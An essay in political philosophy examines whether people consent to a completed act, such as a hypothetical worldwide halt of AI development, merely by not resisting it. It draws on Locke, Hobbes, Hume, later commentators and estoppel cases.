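# Tacit consent through acquiescence to a fait accompli

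## What it would mean to consent by not resisting

Tacit consent is actual consent that a person gives without words, by conduct, silence or inaction. Since the seventeenth century, philosophers have used the idea to explain how a government could have authority over people who never explicitly agreed to it. Courts use a related idea to decide who may still complain about a lost right. In the simplest cases, the silence comes before the act. Cases are more awkward when someone has already acted, the people affected find out afterwards and do nothing, and someone then tells them that they agreed by doing nothing.

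In the test case, one actor has stopped the development of advanced AI everywhere in the world. People learn of this once it is complete, they cannot undo it, and almost nobody resists. This worldwide halt is imaginary, but it is an example of what writers on AI risk call a pivotal act, a single action that greatly and lastingly reduces the danger from advanced AI. Some of these writers have proposed such acts, and others have opposed them. The question is whether humanity's failure to resist the halt would count as consent.

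### Consent and its near relations

Consent changes what one person may do to another. A hairdresser who cuts your hair wrongs you unless you have agreed to it. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, uses this example to explain morally valid consent, the kind that makes otherwise wrongful conduct permissible. Dougherty, in *Consent* (2021), describes this kind of consent as releasing people from duties, so once you agree, the hairdresser no longer has a duty to leave your hair alone.

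Nobody else could have released the hairdresser, and the definition has to capture that. Consent is an act or omission by which a person gives another a right, or gives up a complaint, when nobody else can do so for them. Theorists have sometimes tried to loosen the last condition. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998), the political philosopher A. John Simmons notes appeals to the consent of a majority of one's fellow citizens, or of the founders of one's society, and finds both much weaker than personal consent. A majority's authority over someone seems to depend on that person having agreed to majority rule, and our ancestors had no authority to consent for us. So if almost nobody resists the halt, and ninety-nine people in a hundred acquiesce, at most those ninety-nine have consented.

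Express consent is given in words or by a sign conventionally used to give it, such as a signature or a raised hand. The web summary *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* retells the standard example of tacit consent. The chairman of a board announces that it will meet next Tuesday at eight in the morning instead of at its usual Thursday time, and asks whether anyone objects. Nobody speaks. If the members could hear him and a few other conditions hold, they have agreed to the new time. "Tacit" describes how they agreed. Their consent is no weaker than express consent, and it is actual rather than hypothetical.

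Hypothetical consent is consent that people would have given under stated conditions but have not given. For example, a surgeon operates on an unconscious accident victim on the ground that the victim would have agreed. In the Routledge entry, Simmons separates three versions of the idea: what fully rational people would agree to, what real people could or would have agreed to if someone had pressed them, and what real people would have agreed to if they had been able. Only the last, which covers the accident victim, seems to him a genuine appeal to consent. The other two are indirect ways of arguing that an arrangement is good or acceptable, which one could argue without mentioning consent. Someone who defends the worldwide halt by claiming that humanity would have agreed to it is relying on hypothetical consent, and whether anyone later resisted makes no difference to that defense.

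Retrospective endorsement is approval that people express after the event. In Sun's example, a man who needs surgery on a broken nose clearly tells the surgeon that he wants no cosmetic work. The surgeon, who is good at predicting which results people will like, does the cosmetic work anyway. The man loves his new nose and says he would have consented had he known how it would look. Sun holds that the surgeon still seriously wronged him.

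A person can consent to something without approving of it, or approve of it without consenting, so the two are not stronger and weaker forms of one attitude. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, points out that I can consent to eat at your favourite restaurant while wanting to go to mine. A board member may stay quiet because he would be embarrassed to be the only dissenter, and the board still has his consent. Chwang also takes up an older example of approval without consent, in which thugs knock a man out and so keep him off a plane that later explodes. He is glad, all things considered, that they did it, but he may still think that they wronged him and ask for compensation.

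### Acquiescence in something already done

The people in the test case acquiesce, meaning that they don't resist or protest, whatever the reason. They may approve, be afraid, be busy, or think resistance is hopeless. The word "acquiescence" is neutral about whether they consent, which is the question in dispute.

Lawyers often use "acquiescence" less neutrally, for silence that makes the silent party lose a claim. In *Lester and Another v Woodgate and Another* (2010), an English Court of Appeal case, a landholder called Sherwell had a right of way over land belonging to a Mr Mees. Mees did work on the route that left it unusable, which gave Sherwell grounds to sue, but Sherwell did not complain. Mees could therefore sell his land to the Woodgates without telling them of any dispute, and Sherwell later sold its own land to the Lesters. When the Lesters asserted the right of way, the court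 held that Sherwell's earlier silence barred their claim through estoppel, a rule that stops people from going back on something that earlier words or conduct led others to rely on.

A fait accompli is a change that is completed before those affected could prevent it and is hard or impossible for them to reverse. Both conditions are necessary. A wall that a neighbour builds overnight meets the first, but it is hardly a fait accompli if you can easily have it removed.

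At least one line of cases treats silence differently when it follows an act that is already complete. In *Tang Chi Kin v Tang Fong Chuen*, a dispute over property and forged documents, the victim of the forgery had found out about it but had not told the person in possession. Following the earlier decision in *De Bussche v Alt*, the court reasoned that when someone completes an infringement without the victim's knowledge, the victim's later delay is not the kind of acquiescence that creates an estoppel. His silence therefore could not be acquiescence in the forgery itself. The parties argued separately about whether he should have spoken up while the possessor went on spending money on the property. The case differs less from the blocked path than it seems to. Sherwell's silence mattered because it allowed a later sale to buyers who heard of no dispute, whereas nothing the forgery's victim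 said afterwards could have prevented the forgery.

The same difficulty arises in philosophy, because consent to a fait accompli has to come late if it comes at all. Several critics think late consent makes no sense. One of them, Donald VanDeVeer, called it "surpassingly mysterious" how consent today could give up a right that somebody infringed yesterday, and wondered whether it would take backward causation. Chwang replies that the critics have misidentified what makes ordinary consent effective. He thinks it is the state of not minding, in the practical sense of giving up the right to press charges or demand compensation. People can be in that state before or after an act, so he sees nothing mysterious about late consent. He leaves open whether the state is enough by itself or whether the person must also express it. The answer matters for people who merely fail to resist, because they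 may not mind but never express it.

Sun thinks the timing does matter, and she changes the nose example to show why. In her version, the patient is upset about the cosmetic work, but not enough to press charges, and after a few years he no longer minds. Chwang's account seems to imply that the surgeon did nothing wrong, which Sun finds implausible. She seems right, since otherwise an act could stop being wrong merely because its victim got tired of being angry. But she and Chwang disagree less than it first appears. Sun's patient can still drop the matter, and if he does so deliberately, he gives up a complaint that only he could give up. Under the definition above, that is a limited kind of consent, but it doesn't mean the surgeon had permission at the time.

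An actor planning a halt might go ahead in the expectation that people will consent later. A familiar worry is that this makes the morality of the act depend on luck, since the person may die before consenting. Chwang answers that prior consent carries a similar risk. A surgeon may have excellent evidence that a patient agreed to an operation when the patient refused and somebody tampered with the records. We should judge the surgeon and someone who relies on later consent by the same standard, whether that is what they could reasonably expect or what actually happened. If we judge by what actually happened, either can turn out to have acted without consent. This is a fair point about consistency, but it doesn't show that expecting later consent would be reasonable in any given case, and Chwang concedes that such expectations may often fall short.

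### Three things the consent might do

People who say that humanity consented to the halt could mean any of three things, which the blocked path illustrates. First, Sherwell might have told Mees that it would not sue him for having blocked the path. This would remove the complaint about the original act but give Mees no permission to keep the path blocked. Second, Sherwell might have given him that permission. Third, it might have promised never to clear the path, in which case it would wrong Mees by clearing it.

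In the worldwide halt, removing the complaint would mean only that people could no longer demand punishment, apology or compensation for the original act. But for the halt to last, the actor must keep preventing people from restarting development. Consent might also authorise this enforcement, so that the actor does no wrong when it stops someone. And it might oblige people not to undo the halt, so that anyone who found a way to restart development would do wrong by using it.

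Political philosophers have had reason to distinguish permission to enforce from a duty to put up with enforcement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* gives the example of an army that occupies a territory at the end of a just war. The army may be morally justified in coercing the inhabitants, yet they may have no duty to obey it and may even be justified in trying to escape. By contrast, subjects owe obedience to an authority that has a right to rule in the full sense.

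A duty not to interfere falls between these, and some theorists think it is much weaker than a duty to obey. For example, foreign governments must not interfere with a legitimate state, but they don't have to obey it. The encyclopedia also notes that the gap between the two duties may be narrow in practice for people living under the authority, because a baseball player who ignores the umpire's rulings is already interfering with the umpire's job. The gap would be narrower still under the worldwide halt. If the actor issues only one prohibition, restarting AI development both disobeys the actor and undoes what it did.

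The duty not to undo the halt is also the hardest of the three to derive from consent. Simmons defines consent as giving someone a special right to act where normally only the consenter may. Its main purpose, he says, is to authorise what someone else does, and any obligations are secondary, whereas a promise is mainly meant to create an obligation. Permission can also often be withdrawn. Sun argues that consent to what others do to our bodies must always be revocable, though she allows that a gift of property can be final. Her argument does not settle the question for AI development, but it does show that agreeing to something leaves open whether one may later change one's mind, which a consent-based case for a lasting halt would have to address.

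### The argument to be tested

Put as strongly as it can be in a few lines, the case for consent by non-resistance runs:

1. People knew of the completed act.
2. They did not resist.
3. Not resisting what one could object to is a sign of acceptance.
4. Acceptance so shown changes rights.

Therefore they consented.

This argument has some force. If someone proposes moving a board meeting to Tuesday and no member objects, the members' silence counts as consent. The argument has the same structure, except that it concerns a completed act rather than a proposal. Lawyers have also long quoted a Latin maxim that whoever keeps silent seems to consent. Anyone who rejects the argument outright needs to explain why silence was enough to move the board's meeting.

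Premises (1) and (2) are matters of fact, and in the worldwide halt we stipulate that they hold for nearly everyone. In real conquests and territorial disputes, it is less clear how much people knew and whether grumbling, delay or a formal note of protest counts as resistance.

Most of the objections are to (3). Some deny that non-resistance is a sign of acceptance at all. Others focus on the words "could object". The argument applies only to a person who could object, and neither (1) nor (2) shows that the person could, so someone has to establish that separately.

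The remaining objections are to (4). Even plain acceptance changes rights only under certain conditions, and the Routledge entry lists five kinds. The person must know the relevant facts, intend to consent, be competent and act voluntarily, and the thing agreed to must be something that consent can license (most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to become a slave). The word "acceptance" must also mean the same thing in (3) and (4), but it can mean either a favourable attitude or an act of agreeing.

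The conclusion is also incomplete because it does not specify what people consented to. They may have given up their complaint about the original act, agreed to continued enforcement, or accepted a duty not to undo the result. A defender of the halt has to argue for each of these separately, because the argument could succeed for the complaint and fail for the other two.

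## Locke on living under a government and living under a conqueror

In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), the English philosopher John Locke gave the best-known argument that people can consent to a government without saying anything. Later in the book he argued that people who live quietly under a conqueror have not thereby consented to his rule, and that their great-grandchildren may not have either. People who treat non-resistance as consent can quote the first argument, and their opponents can quote the second. Locke contradicted himself unless the two situations differ in some relevant way.

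### How living in a country becomes consent

Locke starts from the premise that people are naturally free and equal. Nobody has natural authority over another adult, so a person can come under political power only by his own consent. Locke rejects the idea that people are born subjects or that their ancestors agreed on their behalf. A father can make promises for himself, but he cannot give away the liberty of his son, who will be as free when he grows up as the father was. Locke adds that governments don't treat birth as deciding whose subject a person is. If an English couple have a child in France, the child is not automatically the king of England's subject, because he needs permission to claim an English subject's privileges. He is not the king of France's subject either, because his father may take him away and bring him up as he pleases.

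Every generation must therefore consent for itself. Locke explains that hardly anyone remembers doing so because people consent one at a time, as each comes of age. Nobody notices, so people conclude that no consent took place or that none was necessary.

Locke says in §119 that express consent causes no difficulty. Tacit consent is harder. On his very broad account, anyone who possesses or enjoys any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to that government, and must obey its laws for as long as the enjoyment lasts. This applies whether he owns land that will pass to his heirs, takes a lodging for a week, or merely travels freely on the highway, so in effect being in the territory is enough.

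Locke's argument for tacit consent is clearer for owning land than for walking down a road, and *Locke on Express and Tacit Consent* (Russell, 1986) treats landownership as his central example. On his account, the people who founded a commonwealth put their land under its laws along with themselves, since it would be absurd to join a society to protect one's property while exempting that property from the society's rules. Anyone who later inherits or buys the land takes it on the same condition, much as a buyer today may take a house with a neighbour's right of way across the garden. If he dislikes the condition, he can decline the land. Locke compares people who are only passing through to a guest who finds it convenient to stay with a family for a while. The guest must follow the rules of the house, but he does not become the householder's subject.

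In §121, Locke says that tacit consent of this kind binds a landowner only while he lives on his land and enjoys it, because the government has direct jurisdiction only over the land. Once he sells it or gives it away, he may join another commonwealth or help to found a new one in empty places (*in vacuis locis*). By contrast, someone who has expressly agreed to join a commonwealth remains its subject for life, unless the government dissolves or publicly releases him.

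Tacit consent does not make anyone a member of the society either. In §122 Locke says that foreigners can spend their whole lives under a government, enjoying its protection and owing it obedience in conscience, without becoming members. Only an express promise would make them members. On Russell's reading, this has the surprising result that natives who have never promised anything have much the same standing as resident foreigners, who must obey the laws and may emigrate.

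Russell also finds an inconsistency in what Locke requires of heirs. In §§116–117 Locke suggests that a son who inherits his father's land must become a full member of the commonwealth, which would require express consent and end his freedom to leave. In §§120–121 tacit consent is enough for an heir, as it is for a buyer. Russell recommends dropping the stronger requirement, since the weaker one already achieves Locke's aim of stopping heirs from taking their land out of the country's jurisdiction.

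### Somewhere else to go

Much of Locke's account of tacit consent depends on the freedom to leave. If a landowner could not give up his land, he could not refuse the condition attached to it, obedience to the government, and his consent would consist only of being there. The freedom to leave also allows the obligation to end. The obligation lasts as long as a person enjoys land or residence under the government, so if nobody could go anywhere else, it would last for life. Someone who had never promised anything would become a perpetual subject, which Locke says only an express promise can make him. Tacit consent would then bind people as firmly as an express promise, on much weaker evidence that they meant to bind themselves.

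Locke thought that leaving was a practical possibility. He points out that people had often left the governments they were born under and set up new ones, and he describes America as having more land than its inhabitants used, which many of them would have disputed. But he also remarks that new commonwealths multiplied only "as long as there was room enough", until the stronger swallowed the weaker. He doesn't say what happens to tacit consent when there is no longer anywhere to start a new commonwealth.

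Even when there was room elsewhere, a landowner who left could not take his land with him. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, finds an older version of the argument more plausible than Locke's. In Plato's *Crito*, the Laws of Athens tell Socrates that any adult citizen who dislikes the city may take his property and go wherever he likes. The Athenians were thus told that they had a choice, while Locke's landowner is not. Simmons thinks that most people in modern states never face such an announced choice.

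Now that empty land is gone, a dissatisfied resident can still move to another country. He comes under a new government but ends his obligation to the old one, so a weaker form of Locke's argument still holds. It fails for a rule that applies everywhere, such as the worldwide halt, because someone who sells everything and emigrates will find the same prohibition when he arrives. If his residence counted as consent to the halt, he would have no way to end that consent.

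### The robber and the conqueror

The conquered also live in a territory, farm its land and use its roads. Locke opens his chapter on conquest by complaining that many have "mistaken the force of arms for the consent of the people". He says conquest no more sets up a government than demolishing a house builds a new one in its place.

Locke's main example is a robber who breaks into a house and, with a dagger at the owner's throat, makes him seal deeds handing over his estate. The deeds give the robber no title, and an unjust conqueror gains no better one by forcing people into submission. The size of the conqueror's following makes no difference, unless it makes the crime worse. The robbed owner would normally go to law, but the court may deny him justice, or he may be crippled and without the means to pursue the robber, and then "there is nothing left but patience". The owner's son may still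 bring the claim when he is able, and may renew it until he recovers what is his. The conquered have no court on earth to go to, but Locke gives them and their children the same right to keep pressing their claim.

This is about as close as Locke comes to discussing acquiescence in a fait accompli, and he gives the acquiescence no effect on the victim's rights. The owner may die without ever having resisted, but he is patient because he can do nothing else, so his patience is no evidence that he has accepted the loss. Locke similarly says of conquered peoples generally that they do not argue with the conqueror's terms because this is part of their subjection.

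A conqueror might appeal to a promise, which is better evidence of consent than silence. Locke first observes, in §186, that a conqueror who appeals to people's promises has admitted that he needs their consent. He then denies that a promise extorted by wrongful force is binding. Someone who takes my horse by force ought to give it back at once, and someone who forces a promise out of me ought to release me from it just as promptly. The promise doesn't bind me just because I spoke the words myself, and a thief with a pistol isn't excused because I handed him the purse myself. If a spoken promise made under force doesn't count as consent, silence under the same threat can hardly count either.

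Locke holds that even a just conqueror gains absolute power only over the lives of those who took part in the unjust war against him. He gains no power over people who stayed out of it, or over anybody's children. The children come under his authority only by their own consent, and nothing he forces them to say or do counts as consent. Locke writes in §189 that the conqueror has no lawful authority over them "whilst force, and not choice, compels them to submission".

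Locke holds that the descendants of people on whom a conqueror forced a government keep the right to shake it off until their rulers give them one that they willingly choose. According to §192, they cannot be presumed to have chosen it until they are fully at liberty to choose their government and governors, or at least have secure property and live under standing laws to which they or their representatives have freely consented. He thinks the Greek Christians, for example, may justly cast off Ottoman rule whenever they have the power, though it was by then more than two centuries old in most of Greece. In §110, Locke describes early peoples who acquiesced in a family's rule until time seemed to have confirmed it, but that rule did not begin in conquest, and he presents it as mild and inoffensive.

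A usurper takes power from inside a country, by seizing an office that the community's laws give to somebody else. Locke says in the chapter *Of Usurpation* that neither the usurper nor anyone who derives power from him can gain a right to rule unless the people are free to consent and "have actually consented" to his power. He does not say that the consent must be express, so he may leave room for people to confirm a usurper tacitly. But they must be free first, and being free does not by itself show that they have consented.

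### Whether the two accounts conflict

A Greek farmer in 1690 lives under the sultan's government, travels on its roads and has never resisted it. He seems to have consented under §119, where Locke speaks of any government and counts even being within its territory as consent. But under §192 nobody may suppose that he has. Locke can hold both positions only if he has a reason why the same conduct counts as consent in one country but not in another.

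His argument about land contains such a reason, although he never sets it out in full. Under an ordinary government, the landowner consents by accepting land with a condition on it, and the condition exists because earlier owners freely agreed to it. In the conquered country, earlier owners made no such agreement. Locke insists that the first conqueror never had a title to the land, so he could not attach conditions to it. The Greek farmer who ploughs his own field therefore accepts nothing from the sultan, just as the robbed man would accept nothing from the robber by continuing to sleep in his own bed.

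In §191, Locke says that a person who rejects the lawful government of the country he was born in must also give up the possessions he inherited there, but only "if it were a government made by their consent", meaning his ancestors' consent. In §192, he says that the descendants of a conquered people may reject the government and keep the land. So a dissenter must leave if the government is lawful, but if it was imposed by conquest, the conqueror must leave or change how he rules. Locke also says in an earlier chapter that he is describing how governments begin in peace and will deal with conquest elsewhere.

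On this reading the two accounts are consistent, but tacit consent has a narrower effect than it first appeared to. It can bring newcomers and new generations under an authority that already has the right to set terms, but it can't give that right to someone who lacks it. In the earlier example, the board members' silence counts as agreement to a new meeting time because the chairman is entitled to put the question to them. If a stranger announced the change, their silence would not bind them to it. A person who has just seized control is in the stranger's position, because he has no earlier right to set terms and wants people's silence to give him one.

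The reading is also open to objection, because if an unjust conquest in a country's past prevents later residents from tacitly consenting, many governments have never had anyone's tacit consent. Locke denies that the English monarchy rests on the Norman Conquest, but he could not say the same of every country. The argument about land also leaves open whether a foreign merchant who rents a room in Athens for a week under the sultan's protection tacitly consents, since he has no ancestral field there and came by choice.

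### Pitkin, Simmons and Davis

Some readers have looked for the difference in the government rather than the land. Pitkin, in *Obligation and Consent—I* (1965), doubts that personal consent has any real role in Locke's theory. As Simmons sets out her argument, Locke stretches tacit consent until residents give it almost automatically, so even people living under the worst tyranny would have consented to it. Yet Locke denies that they owe the tyrant obedience. Pitkin concludes that residents consent only to the terms of the original contract, which Locke takes to be self-evident. On her reading, people are obliged because their government keeps to those terms, which makes Locke close to a theorist of hypothetical consent.

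Pitkin's reading suggests that conquerors are simply bad governments. Locke's usurper is harder for her to explain. Locke defines usurpation as a change only in who holds power, not in the forms and rules of government. If the usurper also takes more power than the rightful ruler had, Locke calls that tyranny added to usurpation. So even if a usurper governed exactly as the lawful ruler would have, Locke would deny him any right to obedience, because he is not the person the people consented to. Pitkin could reply that the original contract includes the rules for choosing rulers, so a usurper breaks it however well he governs. But then a government's quality depends partly on whether its rulers took power by rules the people had agreed to, so the duty to obey again depends partly on consent.

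Simmons thinks Pitkin has overlooked a simpler possibility. If consent is necessary but not sufficient for political obligation, Locke can say both that residence always counts as consent and that only good governments bind us. Suppose I promise a friend that I will help him commit a murder and that I will give him half my yearly income. Only the promise about the money binds me, and it binds me because I made it, not because giving money away is morally acceptable. Similarly, people may consent to a tyrant without owing him anything, because Locke holds that nobody has the power to make himself a slave.

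This explanation works better for tyranny than for conquest. The promise to murder in Simmons's example fails to bind because of what is promised. The deeds that Locke's robber obtains fail because he forces the owner to sign them at dagger-point. The owner could have freely given his estate away, and a mild and law-abiding usurper also asks for nothing that people couldn't grant. If they had consented to him by living in the country, as Simmons's reading of Locke implies, it is hard to see why their consent would not bind them. Yet Locke writes in §198 as though they had not yet consented. Simmons can add that consent binds only when people give it freely, a condition he accepts in his own theory. But if he reads that condition into Locke, it becomes doubtful that residence always counts as consent.

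Simmons does not think Locke's account of tacit consent succeeds. He suggests that Locke confused consent with other conduct that may bind a person as consent would, such as enjoying the roads and the protection of the police. Any obligation would then come from fairness or gratitude. This plausibly explains why Locke mentions the highway, but it makes his chapter on conquest more puzzling, because conquerors also build roads and keep the peace. If enjoying these benefits were enough to create an obligation, the Greek farmer would owe the sultan something, and Locke gives no hint that he does.

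Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, applies ordinary legal reasoning to tacit consent, which he treats as a reasonable but rebuttable presumption that someone has actually consented. Residence is therefore evidence that a person has agreed, not a way of agreeing. For Davis, people give express consent chiefly by seeking to vote. The earlier article *Locke on Consent* (2012) similarly traces political obligation to voluntarily taking part in making the law, and identifies the oath of allegiance to James II as the practical problem behind Locke's book.

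A rebuttable presumption would explain why residence counts as consent in one half of the book and not in the other. Someone who lives peacefully under a lawful government has probably accepted it, but if we learn that an army imposed it on him, we no longer have good reason to think so. Locke's wording gives this reading some support. He asks in §119 when a person "shall be looked on" as having consented, and says in §192 that the descendants of the conquered "can never be supposed" to consent until they are free. The idea was familiar at the time. Russell quotes the German jurist Samuel Pufendorf, whose work Locke admired, as saying that the circumstances must point to agreement on every side before anyone may presume a tacit pact, because it would be very harsh to bind someone on a slight hint.

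The difficulty for Davis is saying what could rebut the presumption under a lawful government. A landowner might announce every morning that he does not consent, yet stay where he is. If his announcements rebut the presumption, he escapes the obligation without giving up the land, which §121 seems to rule out. If they don't, only leaving would rebut it, and the presumption has little to do with what he has actually agreed to. Davis concedes that Locke's theory, as he interprets it, fails all four tests that philosophers commonly apply to theories of the obligation to obey the law, but he takes this as a reason to weaken the tests.

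Of the three readings, Davis's fits conquest most naturally, while the argument about land deals better with the stubborn landowner, who accepted certain terms when he took the land, whatever he says. Under both, the conqueror must show that people were free to refuse him before he can cite their quiet lives as proof of consent.

### Hobbes on fear and protection

Thomas Hobbes, writing some forty years before Locke, thought that people could consent to a conqueror out of fear and so owe him obedience. The question was a practical one at the time, because in 1649 the winning side in the English civil wars had executed Charles I, abolished the monarchy and the House of Lords, and proclaimed a Commonwealth. The new government wanted people who had opposed all this to promise to be true and faithful to the Commonwealth as it now stood. In the Engagement controversy of 1649–52, writers debated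 in hundreds of pamphlets whether those people should make the promise. Skinner (2012), in *Conquest and consent*, explains that the government needed a theory that was familiar enough to persuade Presbyterians and even royalists but still justified obedience to a power that had merely seized control. *Oaths, Casuistry, and Equivocation* (2001), a study of Anglican royalist writers, argues that the dispute was mainly about the nature of oaths, and whether people could lawfully make promises that seemed to contradict ones they had already sworn.

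On either account the government wanted an explicit promise from people, and did not think the matter settled because they had stayed at home and paid their taxes. Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) gave it a theory under which less than a spoken promise could be enough. He later defended the book by saying it had brought a thousand gentlemen to obey the government of the day in good conscience.

Hobbes says in *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, the fourteenth chapter of *Leviathan*, that silence or holding back from an action can be a sign of a contract if it sufficiently shows a person's will. He also holds that agreements made from fear are binding where no law forbids them. A prisoner of war must pay the ransom he promised if his captor trusted him to pay it. Even someone who promises money to a thief must pay him until the civil law releases him. Hobbes reasons that if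 I may lawfully hand over the money without being obliged to, I may lawfully agree to hand it over out of fear, and I may not lawfully break a lawful agreement. He makes an exception for a promise not to defend oneself against force, which he thinks is always void.

Hobbes applies this to government in chapter 20, *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*. People set up a sovereign by agreement because they fear one another, and they submit to a conqueror because they fear him. If fear invalidated agreements, Hobbes argues, nobody in any commonwealth would be obliged to obey.

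Hobbes nevertheless agrees with Locke that victory alone gives no right to rule. A captive in chains owes his captor nothing, and may justly break out and even kill him. He is obligated only once he promises obedience and the victor, in return, leaves him his life and the liberty of his body. In *A Review, and Conclusion*, at the end of the book, Hobbes extends this to people who have promised nothing aloud. A man who wasn't important enough for anyone to ask for a promise has still submitted if he lives openly under the conqueror's protection. If he lives there secretly, he has not, and the conqueror may put him to death as a spy. A man who was abroad during the conquest becomes a subject only if he comes home and submits.

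Hobbes and Locke consider nearly the same robbery and reach opposite conclusions. Hobbes is right that people ought to keep many agreements they make out of fear, but Locke can answer that it matters who caused the fear. A villager who joins a walled town because he is afraid of brigands should keep his bargain with the town, which did nothing wrong to obtain it. If he makes the same promise to the brigands, they are trying to acquire a right by their own wrongdoing, and Locke objects in §186 that the law of nature cannot oblige anyone through a violation of its own rules.

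Hobbes would deny that the brigands did wrong. He holds that where there is no common government everyone has a right to everything, and that injustice means taking back a right one has given up. A conqueror who threatens people he has no agreement with therefore does them no injustice. The disagreement about promises made out of fear depends on whether people can wrong each other before they share a government. Most of us think they can, since murdering a stranger on an uninhabited island would still wrong him, and if they can, Locke has the stronger argument.

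Hobbes and Locke also use the word "liberty" differently. For Hobbes, an ordinary subject is at liberty to submit once his old sovereign can no longer protect him and his means of life lie within the enemy's garrisons, meaning that no earlier duty forbids him to change sides. For Locke, a person is at liberty when nobody is forcing him and he could choose a different government. The Greek farmer is at liberty in Hobbes's sense but not in Locke's.

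Hobbes lists among the things that destroy states a conqueror's demand that his subjects approve of all his past actions as well as submit to him in future. He thought that hardly any commonwealth began in a way that one could justify in good conscience, and that a ruler who rests his right on the justice of the original war invites the next rebel to claim that his own war is just. People could therefore give a conqueror all the obedience Hobbes thought they owed him while still believing that he should never have taken power.

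## Hume's sleeping passenger and unopposed usurper

Locke and Hobbes disagreed about fear, but both thought that a conqueror needs some kind of agreement from the people he rules. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), answered that hardly any government has ever had it. In his day, Tories traced government to God and Whigs traced it to a contract with the people. Hume granted the Whigs that the first rulers probably led only people who had agreed to follow them. But he thought that agreement was too old, and had been followed by too many conquests and changes of dynasty, to bind anyone now. A defender of consent therefore has to find it in what people do today, and most people stay where they are and obey.

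Hume gives several arguments against treating this as consent. They have different premises, and some fit a fait accompli much better than others. They come close together in the essay, and readers tend to remember them as a single argument about a ship.

### Believing that one has a choice

In paragraph 23, Hume takes up the claim that anyone who lives under a prince he could leave has tacitly consented to him. He replies that there can be tacit consent only where "a man imagines, that the matter depends on his choice". People born under an established government think instead that they owe allegiance by birth, much as they owe respect to their parents, so it would be absurd to infer from their conduct a choice that they would deny making.

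This condition concerns what a person believes, not what he is able to do. Suppose a guest stays in a room all evening because he thinks the door is locked. Even if it was unlocked all along, his host can't infer from his staying whether he agreed to stay. Similarly, a country could open its borders and pay everyone's fare abroad without obtaining the tacit consent of people who had never thought of staying as an answer to a question.

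Hume finds it strange that everyone should have given this consent and almost nobody should remember it. Locke's answer was that people come of age one at a time. In paragraph 28, Hume instead concludes from this that each person finds a constitution already in place and has to conform to it. If one generation left all at once and another replaced it, as happens with butterflies, the newcomers might choose a government by general consent.

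Puryear (2019), in *Consent by Residence*, notes that paragraph 23 can be read as requiring people to know that they are consenting, but he thinks it is enough that they should have known. A man who orders a meal without realising that restaurants charge for food still owes the money if he has no excuse for his ignorance. Puryear argues that educated adults know they come under foreign laws when they travel, and so should realise that they also consent by staying at home.

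This is hard to apply to the people Hume describes. He says in paragraph 7 that in most of the world, a man who preached that allegiance rests on consent would soon be in prison for sedition, unless his friends had already locked him up as mad. We can hardly blame subjects for not knowing something their rulers forbid anyone to tell them. A traveller may also accept that foreign laws apply to him without thinking that he has agreed to them.

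Under a new ruler, nobody thinks he owes allegiance by birth, but Hume's condition still poses a problem. Hume observes in paragraph 22 that such a ruler neither expects nor asks for consent, and that the people know it. Someone who hears of a fait accompli normally assumes the matter is settled. He may believe something still depends on him, such as whether to demand compensation, and he could knowingly give that up. But his silence can't be a decision to let the thing happen if he believes he had no say in whether it happened.

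### The peasant, the ship and the closed border

In paragraph 24, Hume asks whether we can seriously say that a poor peasant or artisan is free to leave his country when he knows no foreign language or customs and lives from day to day on small wages. He says we might as well claim that a man on a ship "freely consents to the dominion of the master" by remaining on board, although someone carried him there asleep and he will drown if he leaves.

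This passage is open to doubt, though philosophers have quoted it so often that it can seem to need no defence. Murphy, in *Consent, Coercion, and Hard Choices* (1992), admits that he once quoted it as though it were self-evidently sound, before work on coercion made him doubt it. A peasant who emigrates may be poor and lonely, but leaving doesn't kill him as it would the passenger. Hume can say that the ship is the clear case and the peasant's is close enough to it, but we then need to know which features of the ship case matter, because the peasant's may lack some of them.

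Lecture notes from Pomona College suggest that the argument rests on the general premise that consent is valid only if the person had a non-catastrophic alternative. The notes give two counterexamples. An army can bind itself by surrendering even if the alternative was annihilation. The second comes from Hume himself, who says in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that a dangerously wounded man who promises a surgeon a proper fee for curing him must pay it, though a man who promises money to a robber need not. Hume attributes the difference to public interest. The notes explain that requiring people to pay surgeons gets the wounded treated, whereas requiring them to pay robbers would encourage robbery.

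The notes conclude that Hume was not entirely consistent. But he can be defended, because the wounded man made a promise and the passenger only stayed on board. The ocean explains why the passenger stayed, whether or not he accepts the master's authority. A lack of alternatives therefore makes staying poor evidence of agreement, but the surgeon's case suggests that it does not always cancel an agreement someone has plainly made.

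In paragraph 25, Hume considers rulers who forbid their subjects to leave. Under the emperor Tiberius, the Romans treated a knight's attempt to flee to the Parthians as a crime, and the old Muscovites prohibited all travel on pain of death. Hume thinks that a prince whose subjects developed a craze for emigrating would be quite reasonable to stop them, to avoid depopulating his kingdom. If allegiance depended on tacit consent, and tacit consent on the freedom to leave, this law would release all his subjects from their allegiance. Hume finds that absurd and concludes that allegiance has some other source. He adds in the next paragraph that a prince would still claim people who left to settle an uninhabited region as his subjects, so they could not have escaped his claim by moving to the empty places Locke mentions.

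This is probably the weakest of Hume's arguments against Locke, because a follower of Locke can accept the result. Few people today would call a ban on leaving the country wise and reasonable, and many would say that a government that needs one has lost its claim to loyalty. But anyone who replies this way concedes that the quiet residents of a closed country have not consented, and can dispute only whether they have a duty to obey.

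### Changing the voyage

In Hume's example, the passenger did not choose to board the ship, he cannot leave it alive, and the master claims dominion over him without any stated limit. Hume doesn't say who carried him on board, so let us suppose the master did. Changing one of these features at a time shows how much each contributes.

A passenger might instead board awake, with a ticket, knowing the ship's destination and rules. In mid-ocean he is as unable to leave as Hume's passenger, yet the master may hold him to the ordinary rules of the voyage until they reach port. Consent therefore requires a way out only at the time of agreeing, and this passenger had one when he agreed on the quay. Staying on board afterwards adds nothing to his consent. In a fait accompli, nobody has that chance to refuse, because the change is complete before anyone can answer.

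Suppose the passenger again comes aboard asleep, but has a lifeboat when he wakes. If the boat leaks, or land is a thousand miles away, little has changed, and the peasant with no savings is in roughly this position. If the boat is sound and the shore is near, and he knows it, his staying is better evidence that he doesn't mind being there. It still need not be consent to the master's command, because the master, like Locke's conqueror, has no right to attach conditions to staying. A usable exit is therefore not enough by itself. It must also lead somewhere different, because a lifeboat is little use if it can reach only other ships run on the same terms.

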